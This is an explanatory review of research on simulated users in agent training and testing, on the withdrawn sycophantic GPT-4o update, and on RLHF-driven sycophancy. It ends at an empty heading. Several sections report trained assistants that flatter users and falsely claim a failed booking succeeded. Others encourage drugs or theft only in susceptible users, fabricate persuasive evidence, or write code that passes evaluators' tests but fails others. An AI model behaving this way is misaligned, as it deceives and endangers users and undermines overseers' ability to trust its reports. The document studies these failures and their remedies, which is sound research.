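CollabLLM's training relied on GPT-4o-mini behaving enough like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely 31 simulated users, including one played by GPT-4o-mini, resemble people. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes bookings for an airline or handles orders and returns for a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in the same 165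 tasks, with three people per task, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

They compared people and programs on four dimensions of behaviour, each made up of several traits. The table gives examples.

| Dimension | Trait | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
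| Information | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When something went wrong, people also blamed the agent more openly, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest an alternative.

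To score each trait, Zhou and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)

If a trait has a value of 0.6 in the simulator and 0.3 in people, the score is 100 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67. GPT-4o's expressions of uncertainty also score about 67, because 14.6% is twice 7.3%. Only the ratio matters, so values of 0.06 and 0.03 would give the same score, and a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower the score as much as a large difference in a common one. The score also compares averages, so if half of all customers are polite in 30% of their messages and the rest never are, a simulator that is always polite in 15% of its messages gets a perfect score.

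The User-Sim Index is the average of the four behaviour scores and two others. One measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The other measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, after sorting the tasks by difficulty. For example, if half the tasks are easy, with success rates of 90% in simulation and 85% with people, and half are hard, with rates of 50% and 35%, the gaps are 5 and 15 points. The average error is 10 points, so the score on this second measure is 90.

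DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The scores for people show how closely the three groups of participants matched one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
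| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Style accounts for over 40% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, and ratings account for nearly a quarter. On task outcomes, the best simulator was almost as close to people as people were to one another. GPT-4o scored even higher on outcomes (90.4) despite a style score of only 31.5, so a simulator can sound very different from a customer and still indicate fairly well which tasks are hard.

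The 97.4 for people's ratings looks too high, given that different people rated different conversations on scales with three to five options. The researchers may have compared group averages for people but individual tasks for simulators. If people scored about 75, their index would be about 89, still 13 points above the best simulator.

The agent's success rate was inflated when simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users, a difference of about 23 tasks out of 165. With most general-purpose models playing the customer, the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. It succeeded less often with the four models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

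The simulated customers also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, then tried it on 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Other instructions might work better. Using more capable models doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic either.

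### When the assistant disagrees with the user

Simulated users can match real users on average and still object at the wrong moments. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied this in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected 1,777 conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's belief, then compared the user's real next message with one written by a simulator.

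Among people who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. Luna's behaviour depended much more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model.

| Share of users who object | Assistant challenges, rightly | Assistant challenges, wrongly | Assistant endorses, rightly | Assistant endorses, wrongly |
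|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 19.3% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.1% | 48.8% | 16.2% | 58.1% |

The last column shows the strangest result. When Luna played a user with a mistaken belief and the assistant agreed with that belief, Luna objected more than half the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained what was wrong with it.

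If an assistant practised with Luna, Luna would object whenever the assistant agreed with a false claim, which might make the assistant more accurate. But the assistant would get little practice at keeping a correct answer that the user dislikes. Few real users, by contrast, object when an assistant wrongly agrees with them, so an assistant trained on their approval may learn to agree too often.

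The result is less certain because it depends on how the replies were classified. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. About half of these messages seemed to restate the same opinion. If 30% to 50% of them count as objections, the 12-point gap shrinks to 5–8 points, and if all of them count, it disappears. A language model classified all the replies, and a different model found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations.

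The problem also varies between simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 objected more often after challenges than after endorsements, and the difference was about as large as people's or larger, but they objected far too often overall. When Huang showed Luna examples of real users' reactions in similar situations, its overall rate of objections moved closer to people's, but its rates after challenges and endorsements remained almost equal. Telling Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown restored the difference, mainly because Luna stopped correcting its own side's mistakes.

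### Learning which questions to ask

Simulated users that don't behave like people may still be useful for training an assistant, just as a tennis ball machine can improve someone's backhand. Researchers can find out by training an assistant with simulated users and then testing it with people.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details missing from image requests. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. They gave the simulated user the full description and instructed it to reveal only what the assistant asked about. After asking its questions, the assistant wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

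During training, the program made 32 attempts at each request and compared each attempt's reward with the average for that request. If ten details are hidden and the average attempt recovers four, an attempt that recovers seven gets a score of 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, and training makes the questions it asked more likely. Details that the assistant can easily guess from the request raise every attempt's reward similarly, so they mostly cancel out when the average is subtracted.

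When a simulated user answered every question, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with each version of the assistant, for 456 rounds in all. They could see the photograph throughout, wrote their own first request, answered up to 15 questions, and could stop whenever they liked.

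| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Total words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |

The similarity scores compare numerical representations of the images and texts, with 1 being a perfect match. The trained assistant's advantages in similarity remained statistically significant after adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions. People answered fewer questions, but the questions and answers were longer, so they didn't read and write less. They still finished about 18% sooner.

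The benefit for people was still much smaller than in simulation. One likely reason is that half of the participants' first requests were at least 74 words long, which may have left fewer important details for the assistant to discover. The researchers didn't ask participants which images they preferred. Quite possibly, nobody would notice an improvement of 0.0075 in similarity, in which case the time saved would be the more useful result.

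The study also shows a mistake in how the researchers had imagined impatience. For some of the training, they picked the number of questions that the simulated user would answer before the conversation began:

chance of stopping after at most b questions = (b/B)^1.5

When the assistant can ask at most ten questions, the impatient simulated user stops within the first five about 35% of the time, regardless of their quality. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated what matters. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help, even when the test users were impatient in the same artificial way. In that test, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

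### The same assistant, trained with different users

The choice of simulated user for training an assistant could still matter a great deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with the same method and judges, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

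The researchers then had 283 people write with two assistants at once. At each turn, the participant saw both replies side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
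| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing user made no detectable difference to people, while training it with the fine-tuned user gave a modest but clear advantage. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did best on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Giving the role-playing user a real opening message and a personality helped, but the assistant trained with it still did worse. The advantage of the fine-tuned user was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing. It was not significant in maths and coding, presumably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person.

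Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulated user more useful for training the assistant, but did not significantly improve the role-playing one. This may be because a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users' messages more closely, while a larger role-playing model only writes better messages.

The side-by-side design may underestimate the value of planning ahead, which was the purpose of CollabLLM, because both assistants can benefit from a question that only one of them asked. If one assistant asks something useful in the second turn and the participant picks that reply, the other assistant also sees the answer in the third.

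This may partly explain why CollabLLM did well with people after being trained with a role-playing model. Its participants worked with a single assistant from start to finish. The rewards also differed, because the program could check the results of CollabLLM and the image assistant against a known answer, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on language models to judge the conversation. Checking against a known answer made the realism of the simulated user less important. Role-playing users may be good enough when they mainly have to supply facts and the reward can be checked, but none of these studies tests this directly.

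Results for fine-tuned simulated users differ greatly between the two larger comparisons. UserLM-8B, also trained on WildChat, had an index of only 62.0 in the customer-service study. WildChat users mostly chat and ask for text, whereas a simulated airline customer has to follow detailed instructions about a booking. A simulator that is useful for training a writing assistant can evidently be a poor substitute for an airline customer, so a realism score from one setting is little help in choosing a simulator for another.

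### Training, ranking and predicting performance

Researchers use simulated users to train assistants, to rank them, and to predict how well they will do with people. The evidence is strongest for training, at least when the simulated user suits the task. Training compares replies with one another, so an error that raises every reply's score equally does no harm. If a cooperative simulated user adds 14 points to the success rate whatever the assistant does, the better reply still scores higher. Errors that favour one kind of reply are harmful because, for example, a simulated user who willingly answers every question leaves pointless questions unpenalised.

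Some gains from training also depend on the particular simulated user. *Interactive Visual Gym* trained a small assistant in a simulated kitchen, with Gemini 3.7 Flash playing the user. Training raised the share of tasks finished on time by 8.9 percentage points when the same model played the user in the test, and by 3.3 points when a newer version did.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, go further and let the simulated user supply the reward. Their simulators write a private rating of each reply before answering it. The resulting assistants were competitive with ones trained using a separate judge, and training took less than half the computing power. The simulators learned to rate from labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from WildChat conversations, so the reward is partly one language model's estimate of what people felt.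 That estimate may be good, but any bias in it would affect what the assistant learns.

The evidence is mixed on whether tests with simulated users rank models in the same order as tests with people. CollabLLM came first in document writing with both. In simulation, the model instructed to ask questions used 12% fewer tokens than the untrained one, which suggested that it would be more efficient, but people took about 6% longer with it. Participants found its questions repetitive.

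The study by Suh and colleagues contains a more serious failure. The table gives each assistant's average score out of 100 in their tests with simulated users.

| Test user | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

In tests with the role-playing user, the two trained assistants looked equally good and far better than the untrained one, but people found one of them no better than the untrained assistant. Tests with the fine-tuned user ranked the right assistant first, but still put the weaker trained assistant 12 points ahead of the untrained one. The judges were the same models that had supplied the reward during training, so the assistants may have learned to score well with those particular judges. Either way, testing an assistant with the same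 simulated user and judges used in its training is a bad way to find out whether it has improved.

Simulated users are more useful for finding promising agents and settings. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) suggest using them to choose settings such as how readily an agent interrupts its user. They also studied their system with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Their data can't show how often it would, because the people in their study interacted with only one agent.

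Using simulated users to predict an agent's absolute performance has the weakest support. Suppose an airline will deploy an agent only if it completes at least 70% of requests. The agent in the customer-service study completed 77.8% with the most favourable simulator but only 63.6% with people, so the simulated result would lead the airline to deploy an agent that falls short of its requirement. Subtracting this 14-point difference from future simulated results wouldn't fix the problem, because the error depends on the simulator and perhaps on the agent too. The airline would have to measure the success rate with people.

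### People who are paid to play a user

The real people in most of these studies were also acting to some extent. Participants in the CollabLLM study were paid $10 per conversation regardless of length, so they had a reason to finish quickly, and they had no use for the personal statement afterwards. Suh and colleagues let participants choose a topic and answer some questions about it first, which probably made the task more natural. The people recreating photographs could see the exact image they wanted, unlike someone who has only a vague picture in mind.

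In the customer-service study, participants read their name, order and complaint from a panel beside the chat. Some may have written very short messages because they were paid workers in a hurry, which would exaggerate the difference between people and simulators. But the researchers used a language model to remove conversations in which a participant had played the role badly. It rejected 15 of a sample of 51, including 6 that a researcher had considered acceptable. Real customers can be confused or careless too, so this filter may have made the participants look more cooperative than customers are. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

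The WildChat users had their own reasons for talking to the assistant, which is a major advantage of Huang's approach. However, nobody randomly assigned them to an assistant that agreed or disagreed. The main comparison also excludes users who left without replying, although leaving may be the clearest sign of dissatisfaction.

None of the studies measured whether people relied on the assistant appropriately, and role-play makes this particularly difficult to measure. τ-bench automatically checks whether the agent left the booking or order records in the correct state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. The check has known faults, so some of those participants were probably right, but others may have believed an agent that wrongly told them everything was done. A real customer would discover the mistake when the refund failed to arrive,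 but the participants filled in the survey before they could find out.

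## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattering its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI had used ratings in training from real people who had their own reasons for talking to ChatGPT. The update made the assistant less trustworthy, although advocates of human-in-the-loop training would expect such feedback to make it more so. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, or affirming what a user believes even when the belief conflicts with the facts or good judgement.

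OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Neither gives figures for the training or the tests, so outsiders can't check the company's explanation.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, including rewards for being correct, being safe and pleasing users. It usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

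Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version of the update that left out the ratings-based reward. The ratings are a likely contributor, but they haven't been shown to be the only cause.

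OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Besides praising users, the model had by then been confirming their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

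### What the tests showed before release

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on thumbs, preferences and usage |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No failure reported | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |

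OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had served as both a training reward and a measure of success. A model that has learned to flatter people for their approval should do well in a trial that measures approval. The same problem arises when assistants are tested with the same simulated users and judges that trained them.

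The expert testers had a different source of information, so their doubts deserved more weight. But testers may also feel that many harmless updates are slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens.

### Why approval can teach flattery

People tend to approve of answers that are right or merely seem right, and training strengthens whichever quality is easier to improve. Suppose users approve of an answer 40% of the time by default, 30 percentage points more often if it is correct, and 20 points more often if it sounds confident. Correctness matters more to these users, but if training on hard questions raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, approval rises by only 3 points, while going from never sounding confident to always doing so raises it by 20. Agreeing with users is also easy, because their messages show the model what to agree with.

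Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training turns a small bias in people's judgements into a large change in behaviour. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × exp(k × reward)

Here k is how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Suppose a user asks whether a café's budget, which leaves out the rent, looks right. Before training, the model points out the omission 80% of the time and praises the budget the other 20%. Raters prefer the praise in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for praise is therefore ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the reward for pointing out the omission, so each unit increase in k multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5.

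| Strength of training (k) | Praises the budget | Points out the missing rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |

Four in ten choices favoured the correction, but strong training almost eliminates it from the model's answers. The same training does less harm to a model that rarely makes the mistake to begin with. If the model had praised the budget only 1% of the time before training, k = 5 would raise that to 7%.

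The café example also shows how changes that pass separate tests might do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores the correction 0.4 above the praise, and the thumbs reward scores the praise 0.4 above the correction. The main reward starts with 75% of the weight, and two changes each lower that by 15 percentage points. After either change alone, the main reward has 60% of the weight and the correction still leads by 0.08. After both, it has 45% and the praise leads by 0.04, so training pushes the model towards praise. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but the example shows that its explanation is at least coherent.

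Users may also be worse than paid raters at judging replies that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person may believe the mistake in the message. They haven't tested this, but it fits Huang's finding that real ChatGPT users objected less often when ChatGPT wrongly agreed with them than when it rightly challenged them.

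But preference training doesn't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

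### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether this kind of training makes people worse at spotting errors. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the reading task, the reward came from models of human judgement. For programming, it came from a script that checked whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

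The human evaluators were thirty-five experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
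| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. With the reward model built for the reading task, the evaluators' verdicts after training were less accurate than chance. Evaluators tried just as hard, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

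The study measured over-reliance directly, although its participants were paid to judge answers and did not act on them. Its claim that standard training caused the problem is weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the program had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of reading examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the text at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to give persuasive answers instead.

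Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The full text therefore seems to explain most of the accuracy gain, while the other changes helped to prevent that fall.

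The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that people with limited time can't check a long text either. This is a fair defence of the uninformed reward model but a poor one of the shortened texts, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model answering the questions read the full text.

The critics didn't repeat the human study, so it remains true that these trained models fooled people. They also doubt that similar cuts explain most of the effect in the programming task. That task is therefore the better evidence that ordinary training can produce models that mislead people, but it had only ten evaluators and a borderline p-value of 0.049.

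### Flattery aimed at a few people

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments closer to OpenAI's method. The assistant was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though these came from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

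Having every simulated user reward such encouragement was unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share to 2%. The assistant still learned to encourage those users, while treating almost everyone else properly. Encouraging harm in all of 100 users would please 2 and displease 98, but an assistant that can tell them apart can please all 100. The simulated users' backgrounds hinted at who was gullible, but the targeting also appeared when the researchers left that description out.

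The researchers designed the simulated susceptible users to reward harmful advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do the same. It still shows why a trial like OpenAI's could miss the harm, because average approval goes up if 2% of users receive dangerous encouragement and like it.

### Evidence from newer models

These two experiments used small models that are well out of date, but more recent work suggests that sycophancy wasn't limited to them or to one ChatGPT update. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In the same year, Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given.

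These results show that the behaviour persisted in 2025, but not that training on approval caused it, since a model could also learn to agree from the text it was first trained on. The work by Shapira and colleagues is more recent and tests the cause more directly, but it measures public reward models, not the chatbots that companies deploy. Neither kind of result shows how sycophantic a particular assistant is today.

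### Better-informed raters

If raters approve of wrong answers because they can't spot the errors, they need more time or better tools. Wen and colleagues list several ways language models could help them, such as breaking a task into parts, writing tests, criticising an answer or debating it. They didn't try any of these, and they note that most earlier studies hadn't checked whether such help works on convincing errors.

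There is good evidence that a better-informed reward helps. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models gave more right answers and misled people far less often when wrong. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests that a reward model does better when it can read the text. But in both cases the judge was a program, and the true answers came from people without time limits or from full sets of tests. A company can't get such answers for millions of everyday conversations, and a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes far less effort.

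Information also wouldn't help a rater who recognises the flattery and likes it. In that case, a company might need raters who didn't write the message, as the conjecture about shared mistakes implies.

### Judging after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for the rating after the person knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which models have it. If the assistant falsely says that a model has it, a customer who rates the conversation immediately gives a good score, but one who first learns that the television they bought isn't 8K gives a bad score.

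Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A language model simulated the customer's decision, predicted what would happen, and then judged the conversation. Its predictions can be wrong, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't make them more favorable by making false claims.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants. Each person received a requirement, chose whether to buy, rated the assistant, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

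| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

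This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because real people made better decisions with the resulting assistant. The two assistants were almost indistinguishable before people learned the outcome, so a trial based on immediate ratings would have missed a large difference in usefulness. OpenAI's trial could have missed such a difference for the same reason, though the company did promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

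The shopping task suits delayed judgement unusually well, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact and participants found out within minutes. If someone asks whether to confront their brother, the outcome may take months and still not show whether the advice was good. A person might also stay satisfied with flattery for a long time. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, training on delayed judgements improved the assistant's score only slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate judgements raised it to 70.0%.

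### A separate reward for honesty

A developer could also keep the approval reward and subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with something false. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the café example it is 0.41, the same as the advantage raters gave to praise. The two answers then have equal rewards, so the model keeps praising the flawed budget 20% of the time, however strong the training. Reducing that share would require a larger penalty.

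The penalty depends on a program that can recognise false agreement. An assistant might learn to stop saying "you're right" but mention only facts that support the user, and a crude detector would miss this. Penalising all agreement would be worse, since users are often right. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their correction in full training, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers.

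OpenAI already used rewards besides user approval, and by its own account the main one had been limiting sycophancy until the update weakened it. A separate reward protects users only while it carries enough weight, so developers would have to recheck the balance whenever they changed the other rewards.

### Tests that can block a release

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and users like the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' judgements more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Under the blocking rule, the testers' doubts might have stopped the April update.

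Standard tests can miss harmful behaviour, though. When Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative assistants for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores were often close to the original model's. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved some scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

Random sampling can similarly miss rare users. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations will include none of them. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, where the targeted behaviour should appear. In their experiments, a language model judge could recognise open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering. When they used such a judge to remove bad examples from the booking task, the assistant stopped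 lying about the failed booking and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Human testers may notice a change that nobody has written a test for, as some did in April 2025. A company would need to record testers' doubts before every release, including the releases that go well, to know how far to trust them. A vague warning would be a good reason to wait if testers had doubts about one update in twenty, but not if they had doubts about nine in ten, since blocking every update they doubted would then stop almost all of them.

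## Whether people can tell that an update improved an agent

OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT worse, even though it had tests, expert testers and a trial with users. Someone who corrects an agent usually has much less evidence. If they wrongly think their corrections improved the agent, they may start relying on it where they shouldn't. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested how well people can tell whether an update based on their own feedback improved an agent.

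### Five rounds of corrections

The agent in the study collects coloured balls on a grid. It gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. A blue ball ten steps away is therefore worth 3 points, or 0 if the agent crosses one lava tile to reach it.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and marked the moves they would have made differently. The researchers had already trained a small set of agents with different preferences about balls and lava, and the program then picked the one that agreed with most of the participant's corrections so far. Participants knew an update could make the agent worse, and most could choose between the old agent and the new one.

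The study compared four ways of showing people what had changed. Of the 308 people recruited online, 280 remained in the analysis.

| Group | What people saw after an update | People |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice about keeping it | 69 |
| Same board | Both agents on the board the person had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both agents on a randomly chosen board | 76 |
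| Largest difference | Both agents on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

Updates could make the agent worse because the corrections covered so few boards. If all of someone's corrections steer the agent towards a blue ball on a board with no lava in the way, the closest match in the bank may be an agent that heads straight for blue balls everywhere, even through lava. In the group without a choice, 74% of updates raised the agent's score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised its average over a set of 18 boards.

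### What people noticed

People who saw the same board again were good at judging the agents on that board. They chose the new agent 89.8% of the time when it was better there, compared with 77.7% in the largest-difference group. But they rejected it only 42.0% of the time when it was no better across all 18 boards, compared with 72.7% in the largest-difference group.

The reported test statistic is consistent with 29 correct rejections out of 69 and 56 out of 77, so this result is based on about one bad update per person. The difference between the two rates is still too large to be explained by chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute the lower rate to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. But someone who always assumed this would have rejected nothing, and 29 out of 69 is not clearly different from random guessing.

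The same-board group may have drawn a sensible conclusion from what it saw. If 74% of updates help on the corrected board and 65% help overall, at least 9 in 100 help on that board without helping overall. That is about a quarter of the 35 that don't help overall, and nobody could identify those 9 by watching the corrected board. This group still gave its demonstrations the highest rating for showing how feedback had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, against 4.55 in the largest-difference group). The demonstrations probably did show this, but that didn't help the group judge the agent as a whole.

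The largest-difference method has a practical problem because the program needs the true scores to choose the board. With those scores, the program could identify the better agent and reject bad updates by itself. People often give feedback because nobody has managed to write down a reliable score. A program could instead look for situations where the two agents act most differently, but the study didn't test how well that works.

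Showing the board with the largest difference can also mislead. If a new agent gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 8 on the last, its average rises by half a point, but the participant sees the loss. A person might still reasonably want to know about that loss. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) applied a similar idea to a single policy by showing people how a robot would act in the situations it treats as critical. This helped them decide whether to deploy the robot and when to take control from it.

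### How a more accurate agent can make a worse partner

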